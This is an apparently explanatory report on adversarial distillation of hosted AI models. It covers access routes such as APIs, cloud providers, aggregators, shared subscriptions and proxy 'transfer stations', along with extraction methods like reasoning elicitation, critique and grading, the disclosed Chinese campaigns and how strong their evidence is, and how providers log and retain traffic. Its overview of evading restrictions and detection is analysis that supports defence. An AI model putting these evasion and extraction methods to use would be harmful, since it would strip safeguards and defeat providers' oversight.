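# How capabilities are extracted from hosted AI models: APIs, cloud providers, aggregators, shared subscriptions and proxy networks

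## Hosted models, what can be copied from them, and what a provider sees

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on servers controlled by its developer or a partner. Customers send it text or images and receive its outputs, but not the model itself. Most users of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini access them this way. Some customers store the outputs in bulk and train their own model on them, a technique called distillation. Distilling a hosted model without the developer's permission, usually against its terms of use, is commonly called adversarial distillation.

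In September 2026 three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from hosted AI models through millions of requests. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), describes requests sent through the developers' own programming interfaces, cloud companies, aggregators that bundle many developers' models, premium subscriptions shared by whole teams, and a grey market of proxies nicknamed "transfer stations". Each of these access pathways gives the company running the model different information about who is sending the requests.

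### What a customer buys

Customers of a hosted model never get its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run the model independently. Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file that holds them is probably several terabytes for today's leading models. Some developers publish this file. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* contrasts the American companies with Chinese developers, many of whose flagship models are "open-weight" in this sense. Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't see what they do with it or take it back, but a request to a hosted model always arrives at a machine where the operator can log or refuse it.

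A customer opens an account to send requests, and the account links a name to an email address, a billing address and usually a card. People mostly use the model through an app or a website, while software uses an application programming interface (API). Each API request includes an API key, a secret string of characters that authorizes the request and identifies the account to charge. Anyone who holds the key can spend the account's money, so stolen keys have resale value.

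Providers measure use in tokens, the small pieces of text (a short word, or part of a longer one) that a language model reads and writes. Customers of the native API, the interface that the developer itself sells, pay for the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes. Anthropic's customers buy credits in advance, and everyone in the organisation draws on the same balance, as Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits* explains. A subscription gives one person a usage allowance for a flat price, and heavy use of it can cost far less than the same use through the API.

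A rate limit caps how quickly a customer can use a model. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute across a whole organisation, and raises the limits as the organisation moves up through tiers named Start, Build and Scale (Anthropic, *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*). A customer who exceeds a limit receives an error message and a waiting time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* also describes spend limits, which cap the bill. Both kinds of limit restrain a single organisation but are much less effective against an account pool, a set of accounts that one operator runs and spreads requests across, because each account has its own allowance.

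Developers also set regional restrictions on where they will sell. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, a policy it restates in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Registration requirements are one way to enforce such a rule. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* says a new account needs, among other things, a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address.

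### How distillation works

Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces distillation to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his team found that a small classification model could learn from the labels a larger one produced. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google named the larger model the teacher and the smaller one the student, and both terms are still used. DistilBERT, a 2019 language model from the company Hugging Face, was 40 percent smaller than its teacher and kept 97 percent of the teacher's performance.

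In the simplest version for a language model, the distiller sends a large set of prompts to the teacher and stores each reply. The distiller then adjusts the weights of a pretrained student model until the stored replies become likely answers to their prompts. If x is a prompt, y is the teacher's reply, and q(y | x) is the probability that the student would produce y in answer to x, the goal of training is to find the student weights that maximize the sum of log q(y | x) over all the stored pairs. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with another model's text in place of human-written examples. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling from text alone, treats this method as the dominant approach.

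A developer distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's token probabilities as well as its text. Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token it might write, and these probabilities show which other wordings were nearly as good. Someone outside the company usually has to use "black-box" distillation. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines this as training a student with access only to the teacher's text, and not to its token probabilities, weights or hidden states (the intermediate numbers it computes).

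Toner describes distillation as one part of a larger training pipeline, used to speed up or skip some phases of a company's own work. The company still needs a decent base model and the chips to train it, so distillation does not steal a model in the way that copying the weights would. How much the company gains is disputed. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman favour sanctions on the companies involved, but concede that another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a company's existing training data and that the resulting model doesn't always improve.

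Developers routinely distil their own models because small models are cheap to run. Google, for example, distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Some developers also sell the technique. In October 2024, OpenAI was encouraging customers to distil its leading models through its API and giving them instructions for doing so. Academic researchers distil commercial models too, and Toner reports that the field largely accepts this as long as the researchers aren't building a competitor.

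Adversarial distillation uses the same training step as other distillation, but without the model provider's permission. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* quotes a memo in which OpenAI accepts legitimate uses but forbids customers to build "imitation frontier AI models" from its outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reserves the term for extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. That definition would exclude an American start-up that copied Claude against Anthropic's terms, though Anthropic's logs might look much the same in both cases.

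Developers object to distillation on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. A student model can learn a skill from its teacher, such as finding software vulnerabilities, without learning the safeguards around that skill. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, gives the example of a distilled model that helps with cyberattacks the original would have refused to support.

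### What distillers ask for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the fullest public list of extraction methods in its *Issue Brief* (February 2026). Most of the list concerns the chain of thought, the written intermediate reasoning that a model produces before its answer. Developers generally hide the full version and show users a summary, since the hidden text can contain information that the answer leaves out.

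In an internal study of its own product, OpenAI tried to measure how much hiding a model's exact reasoning hinders copying. It trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's coding and defensive-security work, one with the exact reasoning and the other with what an ordinary user sees. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. After a further round of training, it stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the other copy did better with less computing, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

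The most direct method is to ask the model for its reasoning. The distiller sends hard science problems, or questions about an image or a PDF, with an instruction to show every step, and stores the prompt, reasoning and answer together. Anthropic observed a variant in which the prompts contained a finished response and asked Claude to imagine and write out the thinking behind it. This reconstruction may not match how the model reached the response, but a student model can still be trained on the step-by-step text.

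In critiquing, the distiller gives the stronger model a chain of thought, perhaps the student's own, and asks it to find the faults and improve the reasoning. The corrections show how the stronger model would have structured the problem. In grading, the distiller uses the stronger model as an "autograder", a common way for developers to mark other models' work, but asks for the full reasoning behind the mark, including the criteria and their weights. The marks can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A strong grader is valuable because, as CNAS explains, almost any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether somebody has converted an entire codebase to another language without breaking it.

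The Forum's next item has the slightly misleading label "prompt generation for reinforcement learning". What the Forum describes is a contest. The same prompts go to teacher and student, and a third model, the discriminator, learns to tell their replies apart. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), by Ye and colleagues, sets out a version of this. The discriminator gives each reply a score D, and the method models the chance that the teacher's reply beats the student's as

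1 / (1 + exp(D(student's reply) − D(teacher's reply))).

Training the discriminator raises that chance, and training the student lowers it by raising the student's own score. Over many rounds, the student's answers come to resemble the teacher's. The comparison happens on the distiller's machines, so the provider sees only the prompts. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions a related method in which the teacher scores the student's attempts in words, so the hosted model would presumably also receive those attempts throughout training.

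People also use hosted models to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, which uses up tasks quickly. Anthropic says some campaigns used Claude to produce tens of thousands of unique tasks.

The simplest method on the Forum's list is synthetic data generation, in which a developer sends carefully chosen prompts to a hosted model, collects the replies, and fine-tunes another model on the pairs. CNAS adds data cleaning, in which the hosted model filters duplicates and errors out of a training set from another source. A model trained on the cleaned set may never be trained on a sentence the hosted model wrote.

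The Forum says distillers target specific capabilities, including mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and tool use, image interpretation, and general problem-solving. It also concedes that every method it describes has benign uses. A teacher who wants worked solutions or a software company with an automated marking system sends the same kind of prompts as a distiller.

### What one request tells the provider

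Suppose a program at a small firm in Lyon sends a question to a hosted model. The program packs the prompt together with the firm's API key and sends both over the internet. The provider, meaning whichever company runs the servers that answer, receives them from some network address. Its software looks up the key, finds the account, and checks the balance and the rate limit. Automatic classifiers may scan the prompt for misuse. The model then writes its reply, the provider counts the tokens and charges for them, and the reply goes back to Lyon. From this one exchange, and the record it leaves, the provider may learn five things:

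1. Identity: which account and key sent the request, how old the account is, and what person or company claims to own it.
2. Payment: which card, credit balance or invoice covers the cost, and whether other accounts use the same one.
3. Network origin: the address the request came from, whether it belongs to an office, a home or a data centre, and whether it fits the country on the account.
4. Content: the prompt and the reply.
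5. Pattern over time: how much the account sends, at what hours, how repetitive the requests are, and how closely they match other accounts' requests.

This report compares the pathways on these five. CNAS uses four and counts payment as part of identity, but payment details don't always show who is using an account. On a shared subscription, the card may be genuine while most of the users are unknown to the provider. Anthropic also cites shared payment methods as one sign that supposedly separate accounts in a campaign belonged together.

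Some of the information a provider sees is more reliable than the rest. Identity is only what the customer claims, and the network address is only that of the last machine on the route. Content is much harder to disguise, because the model has to process the prompt to answer it. CNAS points out that even a transfer station can't hide the prompt from whoever runs the model. But content alone proves very little. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had received, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, as any consultant might. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

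The pattern of requests is therefore the most revealing thing a provider can see, but also the easiest to miss, because the provider has to connect the requests first. Some signs appear within a single account, such as use around the clock with no idle periods, which is one of the indicators from the US advisory that Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports. Others appear only across accounts or companies. If a distiller splits its GPT-5.5 queries among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each company sees only part of the pattern.

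### The five pathways and the people on them

| Pathway | Who holds the customer relationship | How the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Native API | The developer | By the token; at Anthropic, from prepaid credits |
| Cloud provider | Usually the cloud company | By usage, through the cloud account |
| Aggregator | The aggregator | Through one aggregator account that covers many developers' models |
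| Shared subscription | The developer, with a single subscriber | A flat price for one plan, which several users may split |
| Transfer station | The station's operator | To the operator, often in yuan through WeChat or Alipay |

The cloud row covers more than one arrangement. When a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for models from many developers, the request goes to Amazon, which CNAS notes promises not to share inputs or outputs with the model's developer. Anthropic may therefore learn little or nothing about the exchange, including its content. Amazon's customers can also buy Claude through a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS. According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, Anthropic manages that product's rate limits itself, using the same schedule of limits as its own API.

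The first three pathways are ordinary commercial services, though people abuse them. Shared subscriptions and transfer stations are irregular by design, and governments worry most about their use by AI companies gathering training data. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, these companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers, and use transfer stations to get around geographic restrictions and make their requests harder to trace.

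Laboratories that distill models are a small part of the clientele. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that the White House and Anthropic misread the proxy economy when they treat it as something a few laboratories built for distillation. She says students, professors, tech workers and hobbyists buy from transfer stations because the price is low and they want a better coding assistant than they can legally get where they live. She notes that openly run aggregators may look technically similar, but they charge standard rates under transparent agreements, whereas transfer stations exist for evasion.

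Criminals use the same kind of infrastructure. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for its Azure OpenAI platform. The service's customers used the credentials to make non-consensual sexual deepfakes. The three groups can end up on one operator's servers. CNAS concludes that when a transfer station mixes a distillation campaign with translation jobs and coding questions, the company running the model cannot reliably tell the combined traffic from normal use.

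## The disclosed extraction campaigns and the strength of the evidence

Mixed traffic is hard to separate by source, but Anthropic says it has traced large amounts of it to named Chinese companies. OpenAI, Google and the US government have made similar accusations. Only Anthropic has published counts for each company, so most of the figures below are its own. It counts exchanges, each of which is one request to Claude and the reply.

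### The February disclosures

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek.

MiniMax mostly wanted tool use and agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task over many steps with little supervision. Moonshot's requests covered coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. Later, it also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had Claude reason through many kinds of task and grade answers against a rubric for use in reinforcement learning. It also asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks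 DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

Anthropic claimed high confidence in all three attributions. It cited matching network addresses, signs of shared infrastructure, and request metadata (information that accompanies a prompt, such as the account, client software and time). In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. For DeepSeek, Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at the laboratory, and for Moonshot it matched the metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. A match with a named employee is strong evidence if the identifier is hard to fake, and much weaker if somebody typed a name into a form. Anthropic didn't publish the identifiers, so outsiders can't tell how hard they were to fake.

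Anthropic's case against MiniMax also relied on timing. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running and compared it with MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A company collecting training data would switch like that, but ordinary customers of a reseller also tend to want the newest model.

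OpenAI and Google made their own disclosures in the same month, with less detail. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a letter of 12 February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries. Anthropic attributed more queries than that to DeepSeek, whose campaign was the smallest Anthropic disclosed.

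### Anthropic's figures for the summer

In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* notes that this was nearly twice the February total for all three laboratories combined.

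Three months later, Anthropic put the Alibaba figure at over 151 million in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), where it accuses seven Chinese laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the laboratory did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to train its Qwen models |
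| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Answered its own customers with Claude and kept some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Relayed selected customers' requests to Claude Opus and extracted its reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted and cleaned reasoning from Opus 4.8, and used Opus 4.6 as a grader |
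| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to make training data |
| SenseTime | No figure | No dates | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | No figure | No dates | Set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to harvest exchanges |

The totals are a poor way to rank the campaigns because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's daily average over the summer. DeepSeek's total for those two weeks was about 80 times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to it in February.

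The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together, and they are only just consistent. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter took place in May or later, another 122 million must have come after 5 June or been missed in the first count. That would average a little over 2 million a day over the eight weeks to the end of July, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports. So either Alibaba sped up sharply after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later attributed traffic to Alibaba that it had missed. The account numbers are harder to reconcile, because the June letter gives almost 25,000 accounts, whereas the September report gives nearly 5,000 for a first pool and no figure for a second.

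At the peak, the traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts, which averages to at most about 850 exchanges per account per day. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. According to Anthropic, Alibaba turned the transcripts into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

An exchange doesn't necessarily become a training example. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of such exchanges. Zhipu made over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June, most of them to clean up material it had already distilled. Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to build training infrastructure and research model architectures, which helps a competitor but isn't distillation. But Anthropic's counts also miss some of what the laboratories obtained.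 When SenseTime bought transcripts from a data vendor, the original exchanges would have looked to Anthropic like another customer's traffic.

The September report gives fewer grounds for each attribution than the February post did, though Anthropic again claims high confidence. The details suggest that Anthropic saw more than suspicious patterns. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. A laboratory that does this is sending Anthropic its own code and plans. That may be how Anthropic knows which Qwen models Alibaba was training, or why Zhipu's employees gave up on Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic says they switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged the cybersecurity safeguards on those models to be weaker.

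Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same proxy services supply several companies. Anthropic therefore can't have attributed all that traffic by account alone. The 151 million figure depends on how Anthropic divided the requests, and it hasn't published its method.

Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on advanced chips. In February it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for those controls, and in June it asked Congress to close loopholes in the chip controls and penalize the laboratories. These interests don't make the logs false, but no independent party has publicly examined them.

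### The US government's advisory

In joint advisory AA26-251A, issued on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation beyond Claude to GPT, Gemini and Grok. They date the activity back to at least late 2024 and name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. Anthropic's September report covers seven laboratories. It leaves out StepFun but includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies don't name.

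They put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, a far looser figure than Anthropic's, and concentrate on which models each company copied and why:

- DeepSeek used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3, seeking legal skills, writing, question answering and agentic functions.
- Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2, and a "significant" amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.
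- Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025, for software engineering, customer-service dialogue and the creation of images and characters.
- MiniMax took reasoning and coding from Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 for its M2 model. It also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.
- StepFun used Claude and GPT-5 models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic functions of Step 4.
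- Z.AI developed its chain-of-thought reasoning with the help of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from which it had taken billions of tokens by the middle of 2026, as Help Net Security reports.

The last item agrees well with Anthropic's account of Zhipu and Opus 4.8. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may simply be repeating them.

The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak, because the volume of requests shows how much a company wanted the data but is poor evidence of how much the data improved its models. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, but they don't estimate that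 cost.

The dates in the DeepSeek entry are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The twelve include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so neither model could have contributed to that release.

Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December, and outputs from GPT-5 could have gone into V3.2. R1 is harder to explain, because its last major update came in May 2025. In any case, DeepSeek couldn't have distilled GPT-5 through a public service by mid-2025, when the agencies' period ends. Most likely, careless drafting merged several campaigns, in which case the advisory is a poor guide to which American model influenced which Chinese one.

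Moonshot's list also, oddly, includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Training on its outputs doesn't require a fraudulent account, so its inclusion weakens the list as a record of illicit extraction. Running the model privately leaves no trace in OpenAI's logs, so the agencies may have had a source beyond the American companies' logs, perhaps inside Moonshot, though they haven't described one.

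The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" but report no evidence for this. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that the claim is hedged and concerns awareness, not direction. Chinese officials almost certainly knew about the subject after February, when Anthropic's accusations were international news, but the agencies give readers no way to judge whether officials knew in late 2024.

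### Replies from Beijing and from the companies

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, a spokesperson called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. The ministry accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies' own reports show they distil Chinese models extensively. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

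The American side can answer the charge of double standards by saying that it accepts distillation as legitimate and objects to false identities, stolen credentials and evaded restrictions. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so an American company can usually distil them without any of these. The ministry says that American developers abuse their position by writing broad geographical restrictions into their user agreements. Its complaint is about whether the rules are fair, not whether Alibaba or anyone else broke them.

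Other officials were less specific. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, and its spokeswoman Mao Ning told the United States to stop "smearing China" (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*). A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development (The Next Web).

The accused companies have said almost nothing. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Alibaba had also not answered an inquiry from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times about Anthropic's June letter. Their silence isn't an admission, particularly when a company may face sanctions, but none of them has offered an innocent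 explanation of the accounts and metadata that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted an expert, Tian Feng, in place of a company reply. Tian accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of distillers in September.

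### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most specific claim about a finished model concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot previewed in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on some benchmarks. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that he also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between methods of access.

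Critics immediately questioned the timing. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* notes that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July and that the K3 preview appeared on 16 July. Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*, an Italian report on the dispute, quotes two sceptics. One of them, Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, argued that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in about two weeks.

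The timing is a strong argument against the idea that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable, but a weaker one against what Kratsios actually said, because a company could train a large model for months on other data and add a small set of Fable's answers during the final fine-tuning. Moonshot also planned to release the full weights only on 27 July, which could have given it a little more time.

K3's answers gave the accusers some support. In a screenshot that spread online, the model introduced itself as Claude, made by Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Outsiders can repeat this test, but they can't check Anthropic's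 logs. The result suggests that text written by Claude got into K3's training data, but it can't show which Claude model wrote the text, or whether Moonshot collected it directly or picked it up from the web.

Kratsios published no evidence with his post. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers complained about this at the time. The three agencies repeated the Fable claim in September and again gave no supporting data.

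Anthropic's September report counts against the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable. Anthropic says that only one of its misuse cases, an illicit distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and Zhipu is the only laboratory it describes trying to distil Fable. In the ten days of Moonshot traffic it describes, the great majority of requests went to Opus. Moonshot could still have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller or reached the model through a cloud company, where Anthropic sees less. But Anthropic has the best view of Fable's traffic, and its detailed account of Moonshot's conduct doesn't include distilling Fable.

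### How much the copied data contributed

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, the other sceptic in Punto Informatico, thinks distillation matters less and less. In his view, it mainly transfers a model's style, which is also why a distilled model may claim to be Claude. He says that reaching Fable's level of ability requires reinforcement learning on an enormous scale, which would be too slow and expensive to do through another company's API. He adds that if distillation were enough, anyone could produce a K3, but nobody else has.

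Anthropic's September report weakens one part of this argument, because the laboratories it describes didn't need Claude to take part in every step of reinforcement learning. Alibaba used it to help build the environments in which its models train, while Zhipu had it write tasks, provide solutions and judge outputs. A laboratory that uses a hosted model this way does the expensive training on its own chips. Lambert's last point therefore still holds, since a company needs chips and engineers to turn a hosted model's output into a strong model.

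Anthropic says its own research found that distillation significantly improved coding, agentic tasks and logical reasoning, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. If so, Lambert is wrong that distillation mainly transfers style. But Anthropic's report doesn't give the size of the gains or identify the student models. The choice of student matters because a small or weakly trained model has much more to learn from Claude than one that Alibaba has already trained well.

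American officials have sometimes played down the results of distillation. In April, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", Broadband Breakfast reported. Both officials assumed that Chinese developers depend on American models, which is the point in dispute.

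The shrinking gap between the two countries' models isn't conclusive evidence either. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Distillation, good engineering or smuggled chips could each have narrowed the gap.

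Hancock's position is between the two camps. He says that Americans underestimate the technical skill of the Chinese teams, and that if American models stopped improving, Chinese progress would slow but continue. Elon Musk said under oath that his company had distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, and that the practice was common in the industry. His testimony also weakens the idea that distillation is a sign that a company has little ability of its own.

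A direct test would be to train one of the Chinese base models twice, once with the Claude data and once without. Alibaba and Moonshot could run that comparison but have no reason to publish it. Anthropic could run a similar test by training an open-weight Qwen or Kimi model, and release the results.

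## The developer's own API and fraudulent accounts

Anthropic could count these exchanges and attribute them to companies because its systems had recorded information about the accounts behind them. A developer can record the most on its own API, where customers send requests directly to its servers and hold their accounts with it rather than with a cloud company or an aggregator. But customers supply the details used to open those accounts.

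### From registration to the first request

A new customer of Anthropic's API sets up an organisation, buys credits and creates a key. To guard against fraud, Anthropic may start new organisations on an Evaluation tier, with limits below the standard ones. The limits rise automatically as the organisation builds a history. After that, the Start tier caps spending at $500 a month, Build at $1,000 and Scale at $200,000.

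In October 2025, a customer could enter Anthropic's first tier with a $5 credit purchase and its fourth for $400. Anthropic now tells customers, in *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, that no deposit or purchase will move them up. OpenAI still ties its tiers to spending. In September 2026, it allowed $100 of use a month to a customer who had paid $5, and $200,000 to one who had paid $1,000. OpenAI appears to have since merged its five paid tiers into three, but it still upgrades customers automatically as their total purchases grow.

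A deposit is a weak check against fraud because it shows only that the customer has money, and an AI laboratory usually does. A history of normal use takes time to build, though an operator who also serves ordinary users through the same account could presumably build one.

Organisations that want to be verified by OpenAI must provide a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and OpenAI may check a company against business-registration or tax records. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. This limit was looser when OpenAI introduced the check in April 2025. Singh (2025) reported that one ID could then verify a new organisation every 90 days, and that verification unlocked the most advanced models. Unverified customers could still use the others.

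Google's *Data Logging and Sharing* indicates that the company links Gemini API use to a Google Account, an API key and a Google Cloud project.

OpenAI sets its rate limits for organisations and projects, not for individual users. A key used by one programmer can therefore have the same limits as a key shared by fifty people, and the developer has to tell them apart by their traffic.

### What the developers keep

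| Company | Prompts and replies, by default | Under an agreement not to retain data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | No stored text, unless safety systems flag it or the law requires it; safety-classifier results remain |
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | No text in those logs, with narrow exceptions |
| Google | 55 days | No text, network addresses or account IDs in the abuse-monitoring log |

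These rules apply to ordinary API traffic, and some features have their own. If Anthropic's classifiers flag text as violating its usage policy, the company can keep the text for two years and the classifiers' scores for seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company doesn't retain conversation text by default, except for its most capable models. But the same page calls 30-day retention "standard" and refers readers to the commercial policy for the usual rules, so the 30-day period probably applies.

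Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated systems that scan for violations such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Staff may review a project if it keeps looking suspicious, and Google can then limit, suspend or close the account. Scans for these violations would not normally flag a distiller's request for a worked physics solution, so Google would have to notice how many similar requests the project was sending.

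The retention periods are short compared with the campaigns. When Anthropic reported in September on Alibaba's traffic from May, the 30-day period for ordinary API text had long passed. Anthropic must either have flagged or saved any text it still had, or have counted the exchanges from records without the text. Its Alibaba total also jumped after June. If that was because Anthropic had missed some of the traffic the first time, it had only a few weeks to find it while the prompts were still stored.

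### Agreements not to retain data

Many banks, hospitals and law firms can't let a supplier store confidential material. For these customers, developers offer zero data retention (ZDR), which means they don't store prompts or replies after answering. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all require customers to apply for it.

Under ZDR, classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but nobody can go back later and compare it with others. This makes distillation much harder to detect, because a single prompt usually looks innocent. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it isn't enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing ZDR checks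 evaluate interactions one at a time, and gives coordination across accounts as an example of a risk that requires looking at interactions together.

Some companies lose more information than others under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results. If those include its distillation classifiers, it could see that an account had triggered them thousands of times, even without the prompts. OpenAI treats account details, billing records and usage statistics as separate from customer content.

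Google removes the most data from its zero-data-retention logs. *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* says that Google clears network addresses and Google Account IDs, as well as the text, before writing the log. Anthropic used network addresses and other request metadata to attribute the campaigns it disclosed in February. A Google investigator who opened one of these logs would find neither the prompt nor the account that sent it, though Google presumably still has billing records that show how much each project used.

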